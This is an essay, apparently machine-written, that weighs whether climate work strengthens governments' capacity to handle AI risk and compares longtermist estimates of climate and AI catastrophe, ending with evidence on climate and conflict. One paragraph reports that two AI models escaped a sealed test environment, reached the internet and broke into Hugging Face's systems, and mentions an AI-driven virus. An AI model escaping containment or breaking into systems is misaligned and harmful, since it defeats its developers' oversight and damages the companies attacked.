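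In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) argue that climate hazards could do much more damage together than the sum of what each would do alone. They complain that scientists have mostly studied warming of 2°C or less, one hazard at a time, and propose a research programme on the consequences of 3°C or more. They want researchers to study "risk cascades", in which one harm triggers others. For example, a cyclone that destroys the power grid leaves people without protection from the next heatwave. They also warn of failures that spread across countries and systems at the same time, as in the financial crisis of 2007–2008.

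Their most useful idea for the capacity argument is latent risk, meaning a risk that is dormant under some conditions but active under others. They apply it to recovery from a catastrophe such as nuclear war, when a society might no longer cope with climate damage that it could handle in stable times. Similarly, a government might be able to handle either a series of droughts or a crisis caused by an AI system, but not both at once. Warming could then matter a good deal for AI risk even if it never came close to ending civilisation.

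Kemp and colleagues also mapped where extreme heat and weak states might overlap. About 30 million people now live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C, mostly in the Sahara and on the Gulf coast. In a medium-high scenario for emissions and population, about 2 billion people would live in such places by 2070. Many of these places are in countries that already score badly on an index of state fragility. The map also shows the capitals of nuclear-armed states and the laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens.

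The map gives more reason to worry about nuclear war and pandemics than about AI. Pakistan is hot, politically unstable and nuclear-armed, but the companies building the most powerful AI systems are mostly in the United States and China. Instability in the hottest countries would have to affect those two governments, through migration, war or food prices, before it could change AI policy much.

In a published reply, *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022) object that the emissions scenario behind these figures is implausible because it assumes a world with no climate policy that still relies heavily on coal in 2100. The map shows a world 2.8°C warmer by about 2070, which is roughly the warming projected for 2100 under current policies. Burgess and colleagues add that even in the most pessimistic economic scenario, average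 income would more than double by 2100 in most countries. In *Reply to Burgess et al*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) maintain that catastrophic climate risks are neglected and plausible.

The point about incomes weakens the damage version, since richer governments can afford both disaster relief and AI regulators. It weakens the response version less, because a country can get richer and still refuse to negotiate.

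### Disputes that destroy trust

The bioethicist Nir Eyal gives the clearest statement of the response version in *Longtermists should take climate change very seriously* (2022). He argues that climate change threatens the long-term future in three ways. It could run out of control and make most of the planet uninhabitable. Even the most likely amount of warming could endanger humanity's survival through how people react to it. Climate change could also make people's lives worse for a very long time, which he thinks longtermists should worry about more than they do.

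Eyal makes the capacity argument under the second heading. He first describes how migration and water shortages could lead to nuclear war in South Asia, much as Belfield did. He then argues that climate change would interfere with efforts to prevent other catastrophes. Countries struggling with climate damage could spare less effort for prevention, and countries angry about climate injustice would be less willing to join global agreements. His examples come from treaties on biological and nuclear weapons, but the reasoning would also apply to a treaty on AI.

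He adds that climate change would slow economic growth in rich countries, which would delay technologies that protect against extinction. This part of the argument is weak for AI, because slower growth would also delay dangerous technologies, including advanced AI, and might give governments more time to prepare. Slower growth would make AI riskier only if it delayed progress on safety more than AI development.

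When a commenter questioned the link between climate change and cooperation, Eyal described two mechanisms. The first is that countries furious with one another cooperate badly, even on shared problems. He pointed out that the war in Ukraine had set back progress on climate change.

The second is closer to hostage-taking, though nobody has to act in bad faith. Suppose a country urgently needs flood relief, or permission for its people to emigrate, and richer countries don't much care. The country can refuse to cooperate on something the richer countries want until they help. The richer countries may feel blackmailed and walk away, and then the talks on the shared problem collapse. Eyal thinks this happened in recent discussions of the Biological Weapons Convention, where poorer countries urgently needed development aid. He expects climate change to create many such needs.

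Both mechanisms are plausible, but neither example shows a climate dispute damaging talks on another subject. In one, a war damaged cooperation on climate change, and in the other, the dispute was about development aid. The examples show that disputes can spread from one negotiation to another, but Eyal has to infer that climate disputes will do so.

Disputes over climate compensation are mostly between poor and rich countries. Poor countries could block a worldwide AI treaty that needed everyone's consent, but would find it much harder to stop the United States and China from making a deal with each other. Eyal's mechanisms therefore threaten a broad treaty more than an agreement between the leading AI powers.

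Geoengineering could divide the great powers more directly. The best-known proposal is to spray particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp and colleagues ask whether great powers might use advanced technology to fight "warm wars" over the remaining carbon budget, the effects of warming or experiments with reflecting sunlight. They offer this as a scenario to study and give no probability.

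In *Existential Change*, Beard and Kemp (2024) add that a response can do more harm than the original problem. If a nuclear war stopped the spraying, the suppressed warming would return quickly. Governments might also use the climate emergency to seize powers that they would not give back. Beard and Kemp think 3°C of warming could be manageable in a world with widespread trust and cooperation, but catastrophic in a divided world that is mass-producing autonomous weapons. That makes cooperation extremely valuable, but it also means that distrust between countries may cause a bad response to climate change as well as result from one.

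Some climate policies could themselves cause the disputes. Just Security, a publication on law and foreign policy, reports that the Climate Realism Initiative at the Council on Foreign Relations, an influential American think tank, has proposed prioritising geoengineering and using economic and military pressure to make developing countries cut their emissions. Even if this reduced warming, the countries under pressure would probably be less willing to cooperate on anything else.

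Burgess and colleagues worry that predictions of climate catastrophe could encourage rash policies. They point out that exaggerated fears of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s helped persuade several countries to adopt forced sterilisation and abortion programmes. So only some climate work makes a botched response less likely. Someone worried about trust would fund people negotiating fair terms for compensation, migration or geoengineering before funding a campaign for emission cuts whatever the consequences.

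### Success that builds useful institutions

Supporters of the practice version start from the similarities between the two problems. Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* points out that both have many sources and contributors, so governments will eventually need international agreements to get everyone to stop. They will also need "administrative capacity", meaning regulatory agencies with large, skilled staffs. *Governing the unprecedented* adds that both problems force governments to act under uncertainty and coordinate across borders, and that the harm from either may accelerate faster than institutions can learn. The Ethics Centre, an Australian organisation, wants the United Nations to sponsor a scientific panel on AI modelled on the IPCC.

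These proposals are a reason to learn from climate policy, but not a reason to do more of it. The IPCC already exists, so governments can copy its design even if climate work gets no more funding. To show that further climate work helps with AI, supporters need to identify something that grows with practice and is also useful for AI, perhaps trust among diplomats or a public that has seen an international agreement succeed. The hypothesis that health agencies lost their skills through disuse would fit the idea that practice matters, but being good at measuring emissions doesn't enable an agency to test an AI model.

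The lessons may also be discouraging. A commenter on *What AI governance can learn from climate* accepted many of the parallels but saw few practical steps in them. The commenter thought they mainly showed how hard it is to act wisely on a fast-moving, politicised problem. The author agreed that the article was more of a diagnosis but thought it held some lessons for AI safety.

Governments that announce climate targets and then miss them without penalty may also learn that they can treat an AI agreement the same way. The argument that climate work gives governments practice for handling AI therefore depends on climate policy succeeding, and doing so through cooperation. We would still need evidence on whether that success carries over to AI.

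### From warming to autonomous weapons

Richard Ren, then a college student, proposed a more specific route in the forum post *Should longtermists focus more on climate resilience?* In his scenario, climate change would cause extremism and instability around the world. Frightened governments and violent groups would then develop more lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person approving each strike. Someone would eventually order an AI system to kill an enemy population, and the system would misinterpret the order and go further than intended, perhaps far enough to threaten humanity.

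This combines misuse with loss of control, a combination Ren at first considered the greatest danger from AI. He also guessed that climate change would multiply existential risk at least tenfold, but later withdrew that estimate.

One commenter doubted every step of Ren's scenario. The commenter argued that experts disagree about whether scarcity causes the kind of war Ren had in mind. The United States has used Predator drones since 1995 because they are effective, even as extremism rose and fell several times, and most terrorist groups couldn't build advanced autonomous weapons. The commenter added that companies have strong economic reasons to build AI systems that pursue goals, so the danger would exist without any weapons programme. Ren defended the link between warming and conflict, called the later steps tenuous and gave up the claim that his scenario was the greatest risk.

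The commenter then calculated that someone who is 70% confident in each of three independent steps should be only 34% confident in all three, because 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 is 0.343. The 34% is the confidence that every step pushes in the direction Ren claims, not the chance of a catastrophe.

How much this weakens the argument depends on what happens in the other 30% of cases. If a step has no effect in those cases, the expected effect of the chain is about a third of what it would be if every step were certain, which is a mild discount for such a speculative argument. But a step might also have the opposite effect. For example, instability might make governments too poor to develop new weapons. If each step had an equally strong opposite effect 30% of the time, it would keep only 40% of its expected effect, and the whole chain would keep about 6%.

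Ren replied that he prefers to think of society as a network, in which a shock to one part can spread along many routes at once, so a single chain was the wrong picture. His longer follow-up, *Systemic Cascading Risks* (2022), gives examples. Covid-19 disrupted supply chains and helped push up world cereal prices by 27% in a year. In Tunisia, food prices reached levels last seen during the Arab Spring, protests broke out and the president suspended democratic rule. The war in Ukraine then raised food prices again in countries that depended on imported grain.

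Ren describes several ways political instability could increase the risk from AI. Nationalism, disputes over refugees and proxy wars could make the United States and China trust each other less, and each would then hesitate to regulate its own AI companies for fear of falling behind. Fear could also increase military spending, and a country losing a war might let its weapons act with less human supervision. People who build advanced AI during a frightening and authoritarian period might also give it the values of that period, perhaps permanently. Ren says these routes are plausible but makes no strong claim about how likely they are.

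Ren is right that several routes are more robust than one. Suppose there are three routes of three steps each, and every step has a 70% chance of working. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 72%. But all of Ren's routes begin with warming making politics less stable, so they would all fail if that step failed. If they share the first step and are otherwise independent, the chance falls to 61%, and adding more routes that share that step could never raise it above 70%.

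The network also includes routes that reduce the danger. A disaster might bring countries together, or an economic slump might delay the most powerful AI systems. So Ren can't use the number of harmful connections alone as evidence of a large effect. His reply defeats the objection that a doubtful chain disproves the capacity argument, but it doesn't show that the total effect is large, or even harmful.

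The response version depends less on this reply because its chain is shorter. A climate dispute makes a country angry or desperate, and the country then refuses to cooperate on AI. If each step has a 70% chance, the chance of both is 49%. But counting steps is a crude test, since anyone can make a chain look longer by describing it in more detail. How likely each step is once the previous one has happened is more informative. In the response version, the doubtful step is whether the dispute would spread to AI talks. In Ren's original chain, it is whether general instability would lead governments to build weapons they would not have built anyway.

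### Does the argument fit any social problem?

Another objection is that the capacity argument could support work on every social problem, so it gives no reason to choose climate change in particular. A commenter on Eyal's post pointed out that many things affect civilisation's ability to deal with its risks. Someone could argue just as easily that the world needs a communist revolution, because the profit motive stops governments from coordinating on what really matters. The commenter admitted that this example was a caricature.

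The premises could be true despite the objection. Climate change, recessions, corruption and pandemics may all raise AI risk by weakening governments. To use the argument to rank causes, its supporters have to show that climate change weakens governments more than other problems do, or that a dollar spent on climate work protects governments more than a dollar spent elsewhere.

Eyal answered that climate change already causes visible disputes over very large sums, and he pointed to United Nations discussions of a global tax to pay for climate damage. This is a good defense of the response version, because countries already argue openly about who should pay for floods, while the communist would have to prove a sweeping theory about capitalism. But other disputes are also large and visible, and Taiwan and trade divide the United States and China more directly.

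The reply does little to support the damage version, which doesn't depend on disputes. Supporters of that version would need to show that climate disasters will strain governments more than recessions, pandemics or ageing populations do. Ren claims that the stresses he expects by 2050 are much larger than those from Covid-19 or the war in Ukraine. But he adds up harms spread over about thirty years, and a government can handle a heavy burden more easily when it arrives slowly.

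One of his figures can also easily mislead. Ren originally wrote that there could be about 216 million climate refugees by 2050, but Halstead pointed out that the World Bank's figure was for people moving within their own countries. Eyal used the figure correctly, but a commenter calculated that Americans would make about 218 million moves between states over the same period. Eyal replied that forced mass migration is very different from people choosing to move. That is a fair answer, but it means the total alone is a poor measure of how much strain governments will face.

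The argument that climate work gives countries practice at cooperating has the same problem, because they can also practise on fisheries, disease or trade. Arms control resembles AI governance more closely than climate policy does. Climate disputes are bigger, but that doesn't necessarily make them better training. Supporters would have to identify a skill that governments can learn from climate work and can't learn more easily elsewhere.

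Ren avoids much of the objection by agreeing that wars and pandemics can spread through society just as climate shocks do, and by recommending that supplies of food, water, energy and infrastructure be protected against all of them. He notes that adaptation received only about 5% of climate finance when he wrote, and that 54% of the members of the World Meteorological Organization had no drought warning system or an inadequate one in 2021. His argument gives donors something specific to fund, but it also changes the conclusion, because a donor persuaded by it would pay for emergency food or drought warnings before a campaign to cut emissions.

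Ren thinks the strongest argument against his position is neglectedness. Large organisations already work on supply chains, conflict and climate change, while he counted only about 300 technical researchers working on AI alignment in 2022. He largely agrees with this objection, but suspects that one more person could still do a lot of good in a neglected part of a crowded field. He calls this an intuition that nobody has rigorously proved.

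### Comparing projects instead of causes

Eyal makes a similar point about neglected areas, and it holds even if AI is by far the more important cause. People rank whole causes but fund particular projects, so a cheap or unusually promising climate project could do more for the long-term future than a mediocre project on AI or pandemics. He suggests research on how climate change could lead to an existential catastrophe, and on which climate policies would do most to prevent one. He also suggests work on solutions that many progressives dislike, such as nuclear power and geoengineering. He later explained that by geoengineering he mainly meant removing carbon from the air, because it could reverse some of the harm already done.

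This is true, but it supports funding climate work only if donors run out of better options. The best AI projects will also beat mediocre climate projects, and a donor who can fund the best project in either field should compare those two. Eyal's point would be stronger if money for AI safety outgrew the field's ability to use it, as in Chuzeville's scenario, because the next AI project could then be a poor one. The point is weaker for a graduate choosing a career, since AI safety is still short of people.

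Eyal doesn't claim that many climate projects would pass this test. When a commenter suggested giving climate change a small fraction of longtermist resources, he replied that they might disagree only about its size. He said that, from a longtermist point of view, funding AI safety and protection against pandemics tends to be much more urgent.

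## The case for putting climate first, and the case against ranking

Some critics reject the AI-first ranking without claiming that climate work makes AI safer. Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, thinks the ranking is a moral mistake because it neglects people whom warming is already harming. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, doubts the probability estimates behind the ranking. Gideon Futerman, who studies how geoengineering affects existential risk, and the researchers Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp think threats interact too closely to assess one at a time.

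### Harm that is certain, present and unjust

Climate change can ruin lives without ending civilisation. In *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (Current Affairs, 2021), Torres points to residents of the Maldives who will lose their homeland, South Asians facing heat that people can't survive, and 18 million Bangladeshis who may have to leave their homes by 2050. The very rich bear a disproportionate share of the blame and will suffer least. Torres thinks longtermism appeals to them partly because it excuses them from worrying much about warming or poverty and lets them feel like better people for worrying about extinction instead.

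Torres blames the way longtermists count future people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who coined the term "existential risk", calculated that 10²³ people could live if humanity settled the surrounding galaxies. Suppose someone could either lift a billion people out of extreme poverty or benefit 0.00000000001% of those future people. This reasoning favors the second option, because it would benefit 10 billion people. Almost any present suffering is outweighed in a comparison like that. Bostrom wrote that even the world wars and the Black Death, though tragic, were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Torres fears that people who think this way will come to see climate deaths as equally minor.

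Longtermists mostly accept the facts about climate injustice. Schliesser (2022), in *On MacAskill’s What We Owe the Future, Part 1*, quotes MacAskill's view that 7–10°C of warming would be "a colossal injustice" to poor farming countries, which did least to cause it. Halstead's report, *Climate Change & Longtermism*, makes the same point about who suffers and who is to blame. Torres (2022), in *What “longtermism” gets wrong about climate change*, accused longtermists of painting a rosy picture, but a reader replied that the works Torres cited predict hunger, disease, refugees and political instability.

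The disagreement is mostly about what follows from the injustice. The formula for comparing problems measures how much good a dollar does, not who caused the harm. But someone who floods a neighbour's house owes the neighbour repairs, even if the same money would do more good elsewhere. If rich countries owe climate work to those they have harmed, they still owe it even if the money would do more good in AI safety.

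This is a good argument for making high-emitting countries pay for adaptation and compensation. It is less helpful in deciding what a donor with $10,000 should do, since the donor could pay for their own share of the damage and give the rest to AI safety. Justice is also a reason to reduce AI risk, because people in Bangladesh have almost no say over what AI companies in California build, and an AI catastrophe would kill them too.

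The appeal to present suffering doesn't single out climate change either. Torres also complains that longtermists neglect global poverty, and distributing mosquito nets may save more lives per dollar than cutting emissions. Someone who cares most about people suffering now would have to compare climate work with the best global health work before choosing between them.

Torres has a stronger case against one of MacAskill's factual claims. MacAskill guessed that even 15°C of warming would not pass the lethal limits for crops in most regions. Torres asked climate researchers about this, and the blog post *Longtermists are an existential risk* (2022) reproduces their answers. Timothy Lenton of the University of Exeter called the claim "complete nonsense". Kemp said that even 10°C would expose billions of people to lethal heat and displace billions, and that it was silly to rule out collapse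 just because farming would still be possible somewhere. A commenter on Torres's article explained that part of the problem is that maize and rice die at about 45–47°C, but 30–34°C during flowering can destroy nearly the whole harvest without killing the plants. MacAskill's mistake is serious, but it concerns far more warming than anyone projects for this century, so it is a better reason to doubt his care with evidence than to change where climate change ranks.

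### Is an AI catastrophe still speculative?

Torres does not think AI is safe, and in 2022 wrote a Washington Post article headed "How AI could accidentally extinguish mankind". The science journalist Adam Becker is more dismissive of the risk. According to a summary of his interview on the podcast Keen On America, Becker thinks that claims of existential risk from superintelligent AI are unfounded and that AI's capabilities are overhyped, and he wants technology billionaires to address real problems such as climate change. Yeager reviewed Becker's 2025 book *More Everything Forever* in *Tech billionaires’ vision of an AI-dominated future is flawed — and dangerous*, and found his argument that technology can't solve problems like warming, inequality and the threat of nuclear war convincing.

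Part of the charge of speculation is now out of date, because AI systems have since done things nobody had seen when Torres wrote in 2021. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed environment during a security test, reached the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*, report the incident but reject Altman's claim. Clark, in *Import AI 467*, describes a prototype virus that runs AI models on the computers it infects and uses them to work out how to infect more.

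The singularity, roughly the point at which humans lose control of AI progress, is still disputed. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Marcus doubts that it will come this decade. But an AI system can be dangerous without a singularity, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

It is still speculative that such a system could kill everyone or take power permanently, and a break-in is a long way from either. It is also speculative that warming could cause human extinction, though the evidence that AI systems can escape their developers' control is growing. Critics who call climate harm certain and AI harm speculative are comparing the ordinary effects of climate change with the worst case for AI. The evidence for ordinary harms is much stronger for climate change than for AI.

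Someone might still prefer climate work because they want more certainty that it will achieve something. Each tonne of carbon dioxide kept out of the air almost certainly prevents a little warming, whereas a grant for AI safety research may well achieve nothing. That is a reason to care about a project's reliability, but it does not show that AI is the smaller danger. It is also a better argument for directly cutting emissions than for a political campaign that may fail.

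### What if all the estimates are too high?

Thorstad thinks longtermists overstate the existential risk from climate change as well as from AI. In *Exaggerating the Risks*, a series on his blog Reflective Altruism, he argues that Ord gave too little support for his estimate of 1 in 1,000 for the climate risk. Ord considered how warming might directly cause extinction and found each route unlikely, and Thorstad can't see how Ord got from there to his estimate. Halstead, after a much longer investigation, estimated that the direct risk was at least 100 times lower.

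The series later covers engineered pandemics and AI. Thorstad criticises a well-known report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith for giving too little evidence that advanced AI systems would try to take power from people. In his paper *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he also argues that self-improving AI systems would run into bottlenecks and that good ideas would become increasingly hard to find.

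The climate example is a reason to be cautious about the other estimates. An inflated estimate for AI would be harder to expose, because there is less evidence to check it against than there is for warming, which has been studied for decades. But that lack of evidence could also hide an estimate that is too low. Thorstad's objections give reason to distrust a figure such as 1 in 10, but they don't show that the true figure is tiny.

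Lowering both estimates together would still leave AI as the larger risk. Halstead's direct and indirect estimates for climate change add up to about 1 in 50,000. Ord's AI estimate would have to fall by more than a factor of 5,000 to drop below that.

Smaller reductions could still matter if we also count deaths short of extinction. Bressler's lower estimate for climate change is 9 million deaths, the same expected number as from a 1 in 900 chance of killing all 8.2 billion people alive today. His higher estimate, 83 million, is equivalent to a chance of about 1 in 100, which is also Hilton's figure for AI. So if Ord is right about AI, it is the bigger threat even to people alive now. If the true risk is well below 1 in 1,000, climate change will probably kill more people on average. A donor would still need to know how many of those deaths an extra dollar could prevent.

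Most longtermists would reply that extinction also prevents everyone who would have lived later. Thorstad answers this in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). Suppose every century of human life is worth the same amount, *v*, and every century brings the same chance, *r*, of an existential catastrophe that ends it all. The chance of surviving this century is 1 − *r*, the chance of surviving the next one too is (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore:

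*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

Ord put the total existential risk this century at 1 in 6. If every century carried that risk, humanity could expect to survive five more centuries. Eliminating this century's risk alone would raise that to six. If the risk were only 1 in 100 per century, eliminating this century's risk would raise the expected number from 99 to 100. Either way the gain is one century, and halving this century's risk gains half a century. That is a large gain, but not the astronomical one that lets longtermists treat present suffering as negligible.

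The result depends on the risk staying the same. If humanity is in an unusually dangerous period and will be much safer afterwards, surviving this century could secure a very long future. Ord believes this is our situation, and Thorstad replies that longtermists need to give good reasons for thinking so. One common reason involves AI. Torres notes in the Current Affairs article that Bostrom and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn expect a well-designed superintelligence to make the other risks much easier to manage. Anyone who relies on that hope already thinks the outcome of AI matters most, so Thorstad's model is unlikely to persuade them to put climate change first.

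### Risks that work together

In *Beyond Simple Existential Risk*, a 2022 talk, Futerman argues that longtermists look for the single threat most likely to kill everyone when they should look at how threats combine. He borrows the IPCC's division of risk into hazard, vulnerability, exposure and response, and illustrates most of it with a peanut allergy. The peanut is the hazard, the allergy is the vulnerability, and being in the same room as the peanut is the exposure. The response is whatever people do next, which may save the patient or make things worse. If the person dies, removing either the peanut or the allergy would have prevented the death, so it makes little sense to ask what percentage of it each one caused.

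The same scheme can describe an AI disaster. An AI system that attacks power grids would be the hazard, a poorly protected grid the vulnerability, and the connection between them the exposure. Climate change might contribute through a heatwave that overloads the grid, although it played no part in creating the AI system. In a list with one row for AI and another for climate change, the whole disaster would probably be counted under AI.

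Futerman also rejects the distinction between direct and indirect risk. He imagines a deadly pandemic that spreads through international trade. Countries cut transport to stop it, and the loss of trade combines with climate change to cause famines that neither would have caused alone. Civilisation then collapses without any single threat being the direct cause. The size of the first shock is not a good guide to the damage either. When a ship blocked the Suez Canal, the disruption to distant trade seemed much larger than the accident itself.

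Interactions can also reduce risk. Futerman studied the case that Beard and Kemp warn about, in which a nuclear war stops a programme to reflect sunlight. His early work suggested that the programme would probably moderate the war's effects slightly, presumably because smoke from burning cities would be cooling the planet at the same time.

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) make a similar criticism of the whole field's methods. They argue that the split between direct and indirect risks depends on which stories researchers find easiest to tell. Climate scientists have a lot of data, which limits what anyone can plausibly claim about warming. Nobody has built the AI systems that longtermists fear most, so people can imagine more complete routes from them to extinction. A field that searches for one hazard capable of killing everyone, they write, "will end up writing science fiction".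 They would ask how much climate change adds to the overall chance of extinction, given how vulnerable the world is and how people would respond, rather than whether it is an existential risk.

Cremer and Kemp also object to how the field defines existential catastrophe. The term is supposed to mean the loss of most of humanity's potential, but researchers have not said how much potential has to be lost, or agreed on what it consists of. Someone who wants humanity to settle the galaxy might count a peaceful, sustainable world that never did so as a catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp think most people would disagree, and that a small group funded by billionaires shouldn't decide the matter for everyone. They propose studying the chance of extinction separately from its ethics, and giving the public more say over which risks are worth taking.

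Their point about evidence is only partly right. More data on climate change makes researchers more certain about it, but doesn't make it more dangerous. Much of that data is why Halstead and others are confident that warming won't cause extinction. Cremer and Kemp don't dismiss the risk from AI. They think delaying or stopping the development of advanced AI would be more cautious than researching how to make it safe, and they criticise Ord for recommending the research instead.

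### Halstead's reply, and the budget that remains

In the discussion below Futerman's talk, Halstead replied that when economists add up the effects of warming on farming, sea levels and so on, they typically find that it will leave the world 1–5% poorer than it would otherwise be. He added that people already thrive in places as different as Britain, where the average temperature is about 10°C, and South Asia, where it is closer to 25°C.

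Halstead then extended his point about bad policies, arguing that Futerman's reasoning would apply to too many problems. Housing regulation and the war on drugs, for example, do economic damage comparable to that of climate change, so they should be able to set off the same chains of failures. If each such problem carried a risk of between 0.01 and 1 percentage points, he said, doom would be almost certain, and a world that fragile would be unlikely to have survived this long. He asked Futerman to describe one complete chain from warming to catastrophe.

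Futerman answered that economic models work best close to present conditions and that we can learn little from them about the extremes. He thought climate change was unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but he didn't think Halstead had shown that the chance was exceptionally small. He was also willing to accept that many of the other problems added to the risk. If the chance of a global chain of failures were 5% per century, we shouldn't be surprised that none has happened yet, since the world economy has been this closely connected for less than a century.

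Halstead's argument works better as a demand for evidence than as a disproof. He named eleven such problems. If each carried an independent 1% risk, the total would be about 10%, and at 0.01% each it would be about 0.1%. Reaching 90% would take around 230 problems at 1% each. But Futerman never supplied the chain that Halstead asked for, and "we can't rule it out" applies to too many things to help a donor choose which to work on.

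Ord also replied, and was friendlier to the idea. He thinks both approaches are useful, but prefers to start with the simplest model and add complexity only to fix an obvious fault. Another commenter gave an example of what the complex approach can find. Researchers studying how islands would cope with global disasters noticed that New Zealand grows plenty of food but moves it by road, and has closed its only oil refinery. They might never have found this weakness by listing hazards, and the government can do something about it.

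Futerman admits that he doesn't know how to reconcile his call for many approaches with the need to set priorities. Part of the answer is that donors can compare the effects of extra spending even when they can't divide the blame for a catastrophe among its causes. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if an AI crisis and a climate crisis coincide, and each has an independent 10% chance. The chance of both is 1%. Preventing either crisis removes the whole 1%, so adding the two contributions would give 2%, twice the true total. But lowering the chance of either crisis by a tenth, from 10% to 9%, also lowers the chance of the catastrophe by a tenth. A donor should therefore work on whichever crisis is cheaper to make a tenth less likely. That could be climate change, but the interaction alone is no reason to expect so, and progress may well be cheaper in the smaller field.

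### Paying for both

Governments have much larger budgets than donors, so they may not have to choose between climate change and existential risk. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that the United States should spend far more on preventing disasters even if future generations don't matter. They apply cost-benefit analysis, which American agencies use to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. They consider nuclear war, pandemics and AI, but not climate change, and they count only catastrophes that would kill at least 5 billion people.

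They combine Ord's estimates to get a risk of about 1.85% over the next decade. They propose a package of measures costing less than $400 billion over that time, and judge that it would lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. Almost all of the money would go to preventing pandemics, with up to $10 billion for AI.

A catastrophe of this size would kill at least five in every nine people, so lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the range used by the US Department of Transportation, that is worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays the full cost at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years. Discounting at 7% a year leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost. Around 80% of that benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans who are already alive.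 With less cautious assumptions, the package would be worth more than 20 times its cost.

The weak point is the 0.1, which is a judgement, not a measurement. If Thorstad is right and the risk is ten times lower, a package that removed the same share of it would be worth only about $65 billion. Shulman and Thornley could still justify the pandemic spending by the cost of another Covid-19 alone. The AI spending would probably still be justified because it is so small. On their cautious figures, $10 billion is worth paying if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe this decade by about 1 in 65,000. Even if AI had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing one, removing 2% of that risk would be enough.

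The same method can justify climate policy. American agencies have used the "social cost of carbon", an estimate of the harm done by emitting carbon dioxide, to judge rules on power plants and vehicles. A rule that passes doesn't have to be a better use of money than AI safety research, because a government can fund both. The whole package would cost about $40 billion a year, less than 1% of US federal spending. So a rich government rarely faces the choice over money that divides longtermists.

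A government may still have to choose between the two problems when a president has time for only one difficult negotiation with China, or a legislature for only one major bill. Cost-benefit analysis also leaves out who caused the harm, so it doesn't answer the argument from justice. And it offers little help to a graduate with one career or a donor with $10,000 to give, even if they agree that both problems deserve far more money.

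## Does warming cause conflict and weaken governments?

The damage version of the capacity argument holds only if warming weakens governments, either by making their countries more violent or in other ways. Economists and political scientists have studied climate and violence for more than twenty years, but they have paid much less attention to the effect on governments. They know least about war between great powers, which is the kind of violence that matters most for AI. Such a war, or even the fear of one, would do far more than other violence to stop countries agreeing on limits to AI, but these wars are too rare for anyone to measure how the climate affects them. Assaults and murders have little bearing on AI policy. A civil war can destroy a government, but most civil wars happen in countries that have no leading AI companies.

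### Violence in hot years

Nigeria and South Africa have different climates and different rates of civil conflict, but they also differ in history, wealth and politics, so comparing them reveals little about the effect of climate. Burke, Hsiang and Miguel (2015), in *Climate and Conflict*, therefore used only studies that compare each place with itself at different times. The basic equation is:

conflict = *β* × (temperature or rainfall) + (place effect) + (year effect) + error

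The place effect covers everything about a location that stays the same, such as its colonial history. The year effect covers whatever happened everywhere at once, such as a global recession. That leaves *β*, which measures how much more conflict a place has when its own weather is unusual.

To combine studies from different places, Burke and colleagues measured weather in standard deviations, which reflect how much the weather in each place normally varies. A year that is one standard deviation hotter than average is hotter than about five years in six. Across 55 studies, a one-standard-deviation rise in temperature increased violence between individuals by 2.4% and violence between groups, from riots to civil wars, by 11.3%. Researchers may publish only their most striking results, so they also reanalysed 24 studies with a single method. Where they could include the previous period's temperature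 as well as the current one, the median increase in group violence was 18%.

Estimates of this kind have fallen as researchers have done more studies. *New Evidence on the Economics of Climate and Conflict* (Burke, Ferguson and colleagues, 2025) covered more than twice as many studies of group violence as *Quantifying the influence of climate on human conflict* (Hsiang, Burke and Miguel, 2013) and found effects about half as large. The table gives the rise in violence for each standard deviation. The first row covers heat and extreme rainfall, and the other two cover heat alone.

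| Year | Studies | Between individuals | Between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 60 | 4% | 14% |
| 2015 | 55 | 2.4% | 11.3% |
| 2025 | 27 on individuals, 47 on groups | 2% | 5% |

Even the 5% may be too high. In their column *Climate change and conflict*, Burke, Hsiang and Miguel project that the warming expected by 2050 will increase group conflict by 4.9–9.8%. They had earlier expected inhabited places to warm by two to four standard deviations. If the projection assumes the same warming, the effect is only about 2.5% per standard deviation. The International Growth Centre's *Does climate change cause conflict* also gives 2.5% for this research. The 5% is a median across studies, and the 2.5% is probably a weighted average.

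All these percentages are relative. If a country has a 10% chance of group conflict in a given year, the increase projected for 2050 would raise that chance to between 10.5% and 11%. That could mean many deaths worldwide, but it would not transform the politics of a typical country.

The effects of a hot year are also an imperfect guide to those of a century of warming. People who know that the heat is permanent can change their crops or move, which would make the long-run effect smaller. But several bad years in a row might do more harm than the same years spread out. Burke and colleagues found that effects tended to be larger in studies covering longer periods, which suggests that people don't adapt automatically. Long-run effects are hard to measure because society also changes for other reasons in the time it takes the climate to change.

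The evidence on violence between individuals is the most precise, because there are many more murders than civil wars. Koubi (2025), in *The Impact of Climate Change on Conflict*, describes a study of 38,870 baseball games in which pitchers hit more batters on hot days, but she also cites research on 15 large American cities over 14 years in which 94% of the correlations between temperature and crime were not statistically significant. Neither result gives much reason to expect warming to make AI policy worse.

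### Civil war

In *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict*, Mach, Kraan and colleagues (2019) tried to find out what researchers who disagreed about civil war could agree on. They interviewed 11 leading experts for six to eight hours each and then brought them together for two days. The group included Marshall Burke and Halvard Buhaug. Burke's team had rejected Buhaug's comparison of African countries as a way of finding causes.

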